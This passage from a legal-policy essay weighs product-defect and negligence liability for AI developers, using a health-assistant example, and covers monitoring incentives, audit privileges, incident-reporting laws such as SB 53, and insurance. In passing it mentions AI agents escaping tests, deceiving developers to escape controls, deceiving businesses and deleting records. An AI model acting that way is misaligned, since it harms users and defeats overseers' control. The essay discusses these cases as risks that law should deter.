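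This is a good argument for duties that continue after release, but the claim about opacity is too strong. Most courts, as Sharkey accepts, apply a risk-utility test to designs, so the user would still have to argue about what a check would have cost and how many safe answers it would have blocked, and the company holds much of that evidence. The FDA's unpublished injury reports also suggest that lawsuits often follow information that is already public.

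Sharkey also expects product law to reach the developers of base models, partly because of *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries* (2019). There, the Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added later. But the Court, applying maritime law, limited the duty to products that require the dangerous part. If a start-up gave its assistant an outdated drug list that the base model didn't need, the base model's developer could argue that *DeVries* doesn't apply. That argument would be weaker if the base model itself had supplied the bad advice.

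### Would negligence make engineers more careful?

Choi objects to a defect rule for nearly the same reason that Sharkey likes it. Choi argues that blaming the product draws attention away from the people who designed, tested and maintained it, and lets engineers distance themselves from the harm. Under a negligence rule, a court would ask whether those people took proper care, including after release. Choi also worries that developers will hand a model to users who adapt it, then disclaim responsibility for what happens next.

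In the health-assistant case, a fault-based claim could produce better information than a defect claim. A court would ask who decided to launch without an interaction check and whether anyone had objected. Other developers would learn which decisions to avoid as well as which answer was wrong.

How much testing this would encourage depends on the standard of care. Under ordinary reasonable care, a developer can't excuse itself by pointing out that the whole industry tests too little. Choi suggests that customary care, the standard for doctors and lawyers, may suit AI better while experts still disagree about good practice. A developer would then escape liability by following one recognised approach, even if most of its peers preferred another. Choi argues that this leaves room for different methods and makes experts explain in court what the industry does.

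Customary care seems to give developers less reason than reasonable care to look for hidden faults. If several respected developers rely on a model's general training and never test specific drug combinations, the health company could also skip those tests and avoid liability. A company that invented a better test might raise the standard for itself and everyone else. Reasonable care has a milder version of this problem, since Choi wouldn't expect a reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research that few others have adopted.

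Choi also doubts that strict liability would force developers to find out more. In Choi's view, it works if developers already know how to prevent the harm cheaply, but otherwise it only penalises them. Choi overlooks the incentive that strict liability gives developers to invent new tests.

A defect rule more easily addresses another of Choi's concerns, that companies may hire outside contractors to compile and clean training data, then disclaim responsibility for their mistakes. If errors in the medical data led the assistant to recommend ibuprofen, the company could argue under negligence that it had chosen a reputable contractor, but under a defect rule it wouldn't matter who had made the errors.

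### Ramakrishnan's version of negligence

Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it covers activities that product law leaves out, including a developer's internal use of its models and how it stores their weights. A product claim normally requires that somebody sold or supplied the product, but an agent that escapes from a test, or a model stolen from a poorly secured computer, may never have reached a customer. Negligence requires only that the developer carelessly created a risk to others, though someone injured by a stolen model would still have to show that a criminal's actions didn't break the causal link between the poor security and the injury.

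This gap matters because frontier developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and some never release them. A defect rule alone would give them little reason to look for faults in those models until release.

Ramakrishnan's proposal to let juries infer carelessness from egregious behaviour borrows the malfunction rule from product law. That rule lets a jury in some product cases infer a defect from an accident that normally wouldn't happen without one, such as a new car's brakes failing on a clear road. Ramakrishnan would apply the same reasoning when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly performs less safely than people can legitimately expect. The victim could then take the case to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong.

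The table shows how the competing rules apply to four versions of the health-assistant case. In each, the user can prove that the advice or error caused her injury.

| What went wrong | Defect rule | Negligence, reasonable care | Negligence, customary care | Negligence with the malfunction rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant has no interaction check | She wins if a check was worth its cost | She wins if a reasonable developer would have added one | She loses if a recognised group of developers leaves it out | She reaches the jury because of the answer alone |
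| The check fails on a rare misspelling that reasonable testing missed | She wins if the court imputes knowledge of the fault | She loses | She loses | She may reach the jury, but good test records should defeat her claim |
| Staff use an unreleased version that corrupts a clinic's records | She probably has no claim, because nobody supplied the product | She wins if the company used it carelessly | She wins if its use broke with accepted practice | She reaches the jury if the error was clear enough |
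| Thieves copy the model, remove its check and offer it as their own | She probably has no claim against the company | She may win if its security was careless | She may win if its security broke with accepted practice | The rule adds little, because the thieves caused the malfunction |

The malfunction rule has some of the advantages of each approach. The user in the first row can begin with the bad answer, as Sharkey wants, and doesn't need to know what happened inside the company. But the company can still use its tests as a defence.

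Its weakness is that the word "clearly" is vague. Any pharmacist would recognise that it is a mistake to recommend ibuprofen to someone who has just said she takes a blood thinner, but judges would have to decide case by case whether subtler errors qualify. Letting more cases reach a jury would also pressure even careful developers to settle.

Ramakrishnan would also extend negligence to some financial and emotional harm that courts normally exclude, when a model behaves much as a serious human wrongdoer would. A business that lost money because an AI agent deceived it could then sue. This would give developers more reason to look for deceptive behaviour, which often costs people money without injuring anyone.

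### How predictable juries' fault findings are

A developer deciding how much to test has to guess how a jury would judge its decisions. Nguyen and colleagues studied this with 199 Americans recruited online. Each participant judged two of four invented accidents involving generative AI: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three.

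Participants also answered whether each party had contributed to the harm, had a duty to prevent it and was able to do so. These answers predicted the order of blame fairly well. When one party met more of these conditions than another, it received at least as much fault in 84% of comparisons, against 58% if the same shares had been assigned at random. The answers predicted the size of each party's share much less well. When two parties met the same conditions, their shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37% of the time, against 27% at random.

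About 36% of participants blamed the AI system itself in at least one case. In 73% of the answers that did so, participants later shifted at least part of that blame to the victim or the user instead of assigning it all to the company. This figure includes people who scaled up every other party's share. A stricter measure that accounts for such scaling gives 27%.

Three participants' answers in the manuscript case show how much this could matter. All three first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. The last two columns assume a loss of $100,000 and a state where each defendant pays only its own share.

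| Participant | Victim's final share | Company's final share | User's final share | Company pays | Victim can recover in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| P099 | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| P033 | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

People who had agreed exactly about the accident therefore differed by $25,000 on what the company owed. In a real trial, jurors would discuss the case and hear from both sides' lawyers, which might narrow or widen such differences. The researchers also taught participants a simplified version of negligence and never asked them whether a product was defective, so the results can't show that juries would be more predictable under a defect rule.

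The researchers also tested whether people would change how they divided fault to get a result they liked. Some states deny a victim any compensation if she was at least half to blame, and some let her collect full compensation from any one defendant whose share of the fault is large enough. When participants learned about rules of this kind and saw what their percentages would mean in dollars, they rarely moved a share across a threshold.

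Nguyen and colleagues suggest making anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI liable for the victim's whole recoverable loss, even if someone else shares the fault. This would help victims when a user who can't pay shares the blame. It would help the health-assistant user less because she is also the victim, and a court would still reduce her damages by her own share of the fault.

Participants tended to blame a party more if it had been able to prevent the harm, which may discourage developers from testing. A developer that finds a fault becomes able to prevent the harm. This doesn't hurt the developer if it repairs the fault, but if it decides that a repair isn't worth the cost, a jury may blame it more than a competitor that never tested. The study didn't examine this comparison, and jurors might well think that a company able to run a test was also able to prevent the harm.

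## Legal rules that protect or require the search for problems

When a company looks for problems, other people can use what it finds against it. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, showed that this can leave a company better off not looking. The argument concerned crimes by employees, for which American companies are usually liable even if they forbade them. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, give an example. If a firm doesn't monitor its staff, they commit five offences and the government detects one in five. If it does, they commit only three, but the government detects half. With a fine of F for each detected offence, the firm expects to pay:

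- 5 × 1/5 × F = F without monitoring
- 3 × 1/2 × F = 1.5F with monitoring

Monitoring prevents two offences and still raises the firm's fines by half. A larger fine only widens the gap.

The same thing could happen to an AI developer. Suppose its agents cause $1 million of damage to customers' property five times a year, and victims can prove what happened in one case out of five. Monitoring the agents would cost $0.3 million a year and let the developer fix enough faults to prevent two of the incidents. But victims could use the monitoring records to prove what happened in half of the remaining three. Society would gain $1.7 million a year, while the developer's annual costs for liability and monitoring would rise from $1 million to $1.8 million.

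The table compares some ways of changing this. The money figures are invented. The last column shows how much the developer pays for the harm, valued at 3, that remains when it monitors.

| Rule | Developer's cost if it doesn't monitor | Developer's cost if it monitors | Payment for remaining harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for every incident victims can prove | 1 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| The same, but monitoring records stay out of court | 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
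| No liability for a developer that monitors | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Double damages for a developer that doesn't monitor | 2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Five times the damages without monitoring, twice the damages with it | 5 | 3.3 | 3 |

The developer monitors under every rule except the first. Negligence works like the rule in the third row when a court can recognise adequate monitoring. Arlen and Kraakman conclude that such rules generally produce more monitoring than strict liability does. But a developer that monitors adequately pays nothing for the harm that remains, so it may release too many agents.

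The last row follows the combined rule that Arlen and Kraakman prefer. It multiplies damages to make up for incidents nobody can prove, and uses a smaller multiple for a company that monitored. The developer then saves 1.7 by monitoring, the same as society does. The rule is hard to apply because someone has to estimate how often incidents go unproved.

Arlen and Kraakman would also reward reporting separately from monitoring, so that a company that monitored badly still has a reason to report the problems it finds. If a hidden problem has a one-in-four chance of being discovered, the penalty for hiding it must be at least four times what the company would pay after reporting it.

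Their example concerns employees, who behave better when they expect to get caught. A developer has to repair an AI agent rather than deter it, and may be able to fix nearly every fault it finds. If monitoring left only one incident a year, the developer's cost in the first row would be 0.8, and the developer would monitor without any special rule. The problem Arlen describes is therefore most serious for faults that a developer can detect but can't reliably fix.

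### Keeping audits out of court

By the end of 1996, at least 18 American states had protected companies' environmental audits from use in court. The company generally had to report any violation promptly and correct it. In some states the protection was absolute, and it could extend to the auditors' notes and photographs.

Arlen and Kraakman object that these laws remove a reason not to audit but don't provide a reason to audit. In the second row of the table, the developer gains only 0.1 from monitoring, so it would stop if monitoring cost slightly more. The laws also favour formal audits over other ways of finding problems, and make it harder to prosecute the employees responsible. For AI, this would mean protecting a manager who read the audit and launched anyway.

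The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) opposed these privileges and in 1995 offered lower penalties instead. Under its Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through a documented audit, discloses it and corrects it within 60 days can avoid much or all of the civil penalty. It must still give up any money it saved by breaking the rules. EPA excluded repeated violations and those that caused actual harm.

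Stafford (2005), in *Does Self-Policing Help the Environment?*, sets out when a company will accept such an offer. Let F be what a violation costs the company if inspectors find it, s the chance that they do, and R the cost of disclosing it. Both F and R include the cost of the clean-up. The company discloses only if

R < s × F

Suppose inspectors have a 10% chance of finding a violation that would cost the company $200,000. The company will disclose the violation only if doing so costs less than $20,000, the expected cost of staying silent. If the clean-up alone costs $100,000, the company will stay silent even if disclosure would cancel the whole fine. An AI developer facing the same choice would disclose a missing document, but not a fault that required it to retrain a model.

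The evidence fits this prediction. Stafford describes a study by Pfaff and Sanchirico, which found that companies typically used the policy to disclose minor violations, such as failing to file a report. *Corporate Self-Policing and the Environment* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations between 1998 and 2000 with 551 that had been caught. It also found that companies used the policy more for lapses in reporting than for serious emissions or permit violations. In its sample, inspections didn't seem to increase disclosure, although other researchers have found that they do.

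Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* found that facilities that committed to policing themselves went on to have fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution, and that regulators inspected them less. But the improvement appeared only at facilities with clean records. Careful companies may have been more willing to volunteer, so the policy may have caused little of the improvement.

In Stafford's model, reducing penalties for companies that disclose violations also weakens the incentive to comply. Some companies that would have complied from the start may instead wait, run an audit and confess. That may be acceptable for a missing permit, but not in a similar scheme for AI, where a model could cause a disaster before the audit.

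### Confidential reporting in aviation and medicine

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and nearly hit the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power to punish them, took over in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System removes names from the reports and publishes the lessons. A pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty if it didn't involve a crime or an accident and the FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation in the past five years.

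The aviation reporting system has received about two million reports, so people are clearly willing to use it. Nobody can tell from the reports how many accidents it has prevented. Flying became much safer over the same decades, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved. Researchers also can't use the reports to calculate how common a problem is, because they don't know how many people encountered it and didn't report it.

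Trout and colleagues recommend a similar anonymous database for AI, run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, with compulsory disclosure of severe incidents. An engineer could then report that an agent had nearly deleted a customer's records, and other developers could check for the same fault. Reports would be harder to anonymise than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft. A detailed account of a frontier model's behaviour might immediately identify its developer.

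The US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects reports of errors that hospitals prepare for specialist patient safety organisations, which look for patterns across many hospitals. Victims generally can't obtain these reports, but they can still obtain medical records and other original documents. That access limits the damage to their cases, although hospitals and patients have fought in court over which documents the Act covers.

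In 2019 the health department's inspector general reported that more than half of general hospitals worked with one of these organisations, and that nearly all of those hospitals found it valuable. The survey didn't compare injury rates at these hospitals with rates at similar hospitals outside the scheme, so it doesn't show how many injuries the Act prevented.

The University of Michigan's hospitals tried something bolder in 2001. They began to investigate errors quickly, tell patients what had happened and offer compensation when the care had been unreasonable. They continued to defend care they considered reasonable. Kachalia and colleagues (2010), in *Liability Claims and Costs Before and After Implementation of a Medical Error Disclosure Program*, compared the two periods:

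| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims a month per 100,000 patient visits | 7.03 | 4.52 |
| Lawsuits a month per 100,000 patient visits | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

Spending on compensation and legal costs also fell. Malpractice claims were declining across Michigan in the later part of the study, so the programme probably doesn't explain the whole change. The study also didn't measure whether patients suffered fewer injuries. Still, the hospitals told patients about errors without any new legal immunity and didn't see the surge in claims that lawyers often predict.

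An AI developer might not have the same experience. A surgeon's error usually injures one patient, who often knows that something went wrong. An announcement about a model used by hundreds of millions of people could alert thousands of victims who had never suspected a problem, as in Ben-Shahar's account of recalls. The Michigan approach seems most promising for serious injuries to people the developer can identify, such as the health-assistant user with a saved conversation.

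### Immunity for disclosure or certification

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed the RISE Act, which would create a safe harbour from liability for AI developers whose systems help professionals such as doctors and lawyers. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a description of the model, its tests and its main instructions, and explain its known limits to the professionals who use it. The protection would not cover fraud or recklessness.

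The bill wouldn't affect a consumer who asked the health assistant about back pain. If her doctor had asked instead, she would probably have to sue the doctor. This would make sense if the developer had warned that the assistant confuses certain drugs and the doctor ignored the warning. It would make less sense if neither of them knew about the fault, because the doctor has no access to the model's training or internal tests.

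The bill would require the developer to update its documents within 30 days of discovering a significant new fault. This encourages developers to disclose faults they have already found, but a developer that never looks has nothing to update. Unless the bill also required a minimum amount of testing, it would therefore give developers more reason not to look for faults. It would at least give professionals better information about how to check the output.

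California's SB 813, also introduced in 2025, proposed that the state approve independent private organisations to certify AI models. In the versions debated that year, certification would help a developer defend itself against claims for injury and property damage. A certifier can update its standards faster than a legislature can, and can examine a developer's testing in a way that no consumer could. But certifiers might compete for customers by making their tests easier.

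A fixed list of tests can also replace the search for new risks. Suppose, again using invented figures in millions, that certification costs a developer 1 and removes most of a model's known dangers. Unknown faults would still cause an expected harm of 4, and another search costing 1 would reduce that harm by 3. If certification gives full immunity, the developer has no reason to pay for that search. If victims could still win half the time by proving that the developer had ignored the unknown faults, searching would cut its expected liability by 1.5, which is more than the search costs, so it would search. A presumption of reasonable care that victims can overcome is therefore much safer than immunity.

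Laufer, in *Corporate Liability, Risk Shifting, and the Paradox of Compliance*, argues that firms may buy just enough compliance to shift the blame for corporate crime to individual employees, after which they have less reason to be careful. *Deterring Corporate Crime* (2022) also argues that countries shouldn't exempt a company from liability only because it has an apparently effective compliance programme. A certified AI developer could similarly point to its certificate while its engineers neglected dangers that weren't on the list.

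### Duties to investigate and report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model does something that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law protects employees who raise concerns.

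The law generally requires a developer to report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers don't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it. Without that exception, the law would penalise developers for running some of their most useful tests.

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to have written safety protocols. After amendments that brought it closer to California's law, the act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident and takes effect in January 2027. Neither law lets victims sue for a breach, but a published framework could help them in a negligence case. A developer that promised to test for a danger and didn't would struggle to show that it acted reasonably, which gives developers some reason to make vague promises.

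The penalties are modest, with a maximum in California of $1 million per violation. If the state has a 20% chance of discovering an unreported incident, the expected penalty is at most $200,000, far less than a leading developer might lose from bad publicity. The laws probably work better through employees who refuse to break them, and through the risk that a cover-up becomes public, than through fines. They address catastrophic risks more than everyday faults such as bad medical advice.

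Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider stronger penalties. A developer that lost an injury case would pay extra damages if it had failed to discover and disclose the incident, or had not taken reasonable steps to do so. It would also pay extra if it hadn't hired competent, independent experts to periodically investigate that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, its directors and senior managers could be personally liable for failing to hire such experts.

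The version based on reasonable steps seems better than the one based on discovery. A developer can control how hard it looks, but even a thorough search may miss an incident. Extra damages in that case would punish the developer for bad luck and make useful models more expensive to release. The reasonable-steps version still changes the payoff from looking, as the row with double damages shows. In that example, damages have to be more than 1.8 times the normal amount, so a 50% increase wouldn't be enough.

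Like ordinary liability, these penalties do little when nobody can prove what caused the harm, and they add no incentive for a developer already facing bankruptcy. Ramakrishnan points out that such a company may even take greater risks, hoping to earn enough to survive. Hamdani and Klement found that very harsh penalties can discourage professional firms from monitoring for misconduct, because what they find might destroy them. Personal liability for directors reduces the bankruptcy problem, but it could make directors even less eager to learn bad news unless a genuine investigation protected them from liability.

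The independence of evaluators is also hard to guarantee. According to Ramakrishnan, former employees of frontier developers founded many of the leading outside testing groups, and some of these former employees probably still own shares in their old companies. The groups also depend on developers for access to models, so a law that required independent evaluators would need to give them a right of access. Otherwise, a developer could punish an unfavourable report by cutting off the evaluator's access.

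Ramakrishnan also suggests penalising a developer that causes a catastrophe after omitting a precaution that a comparable developer used, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe. This reverses the incentive created by customary care, under which a company can defend itself by pointing to what its peers do. A developer that invents a better test would raise the standard for its rivals, and it might welcome that. But the rivals need to know about the test, and developers don't always publish their safety methods.

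Ramakrishnan doubts that even these penalties would fully correct the incentive not to look for problems, and still considers direct regulation necessary. That is persuasive for catastrophic risks, because a suit for damages comes only after the harm has happened. For everyday injuries, extra damages could still be useful where regulators lack the staff to check every product.

### Matching the remedy to the liability rule

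A presumption of reasonable care fits negligence, because the court is judging the developer's care. It would make little sense under a defect rule, where a certified model could still be defective. A legislature could exempt certified models from defect claims, but that would defeat much of the purpose of those claims, which is to make developers pay for faults that a careful process missed.

Keeping investigations confidential works better under a defect rule than under a fault rule, because a victim who can prove a defect by testing the product loses less when she can't see the internal report. She should still have access to the logs and original test results, just as patients keep access to their medical records under the Patient Safety Act. Otherwise, confidentiality would only make it easier for companies to use lawyers to hide findings.

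Extra damages for failing to investigate add more to a defect rule than to negligence. Under a defect rule, a developer that searched carefully for problems may pay as much as one that didn't search at all. Negligence already distinguishes between them, at least when the victim can prove what each developer should have done. Extra damages would still help under negligence if courts rarely recognised inadequate testing, but juries would have to judge the same testing twice, once for liability and once for the size of the award.

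Reporting duties such as those in SB 53 can accompany either fault-based or defect-based liability. They matter most when no victim is likely to sue, since neither liability rule can change that.

### How insurers could reward or suppress investigation

Insurers can change these incentives without new legislation. An insurer wants to know about faults in a developer's model before it sells a policy, because it will pay for the injuries. But if it asks only about known faults, it makes testing more expensive and favours developers that have never looked. For example, a developer that has not tested its model might truthfully answer "none known" and pay a premium of $1 million, while a competitor that tested its model and found a fault pays $1.5 million.

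Insurers can require the same tests from every developer. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers run or require performance evaluations and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system fail, and use the scores to set premiums. They argue that insurers of AI agents can't rely on past claims, because the length of the tasks agents can complete is doubling roughly every four months. An insurer that needs up-to-date test results has a commercial reason to reward developers for producing them.

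Insurers can also notice faults that no single company would. Trout and colleagues cite the Closed Claims Project, which pooled data from medical malpractice claims and turned it into safety advice. They credit it with helping to reduce deaths sharply while making insurance easier to obtain. Insurers of AI developers could compare injuries across many products built on the same base model, but only if they shared their data instead of withholding it for competitive advantage.

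Once someone sues, the insurer may prefer that nobody write a frank account of what went wrong, because it will usually pay for the defence as well as the damages. Trout acknowledges critics' examples of insurers that encouraged companies to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. Insurers have also underpriced risks to win customers, and an insurer doing that has little reason to insist on expensive tests.

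Trout expects insurance to improve safety most for catastrophes that harm people other than customers, where market pressure on developers is weakest. Trout proposes requiring frontier developers to insure against such events, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it insures. In a mutual, each developer would bear part of the cost of the others' disasters, so it would have a reason to demand that they search for dangers properly. But any test it demanded of a rival would also apply to its own models, so the members might agree on easier tests than an outsider would choose.
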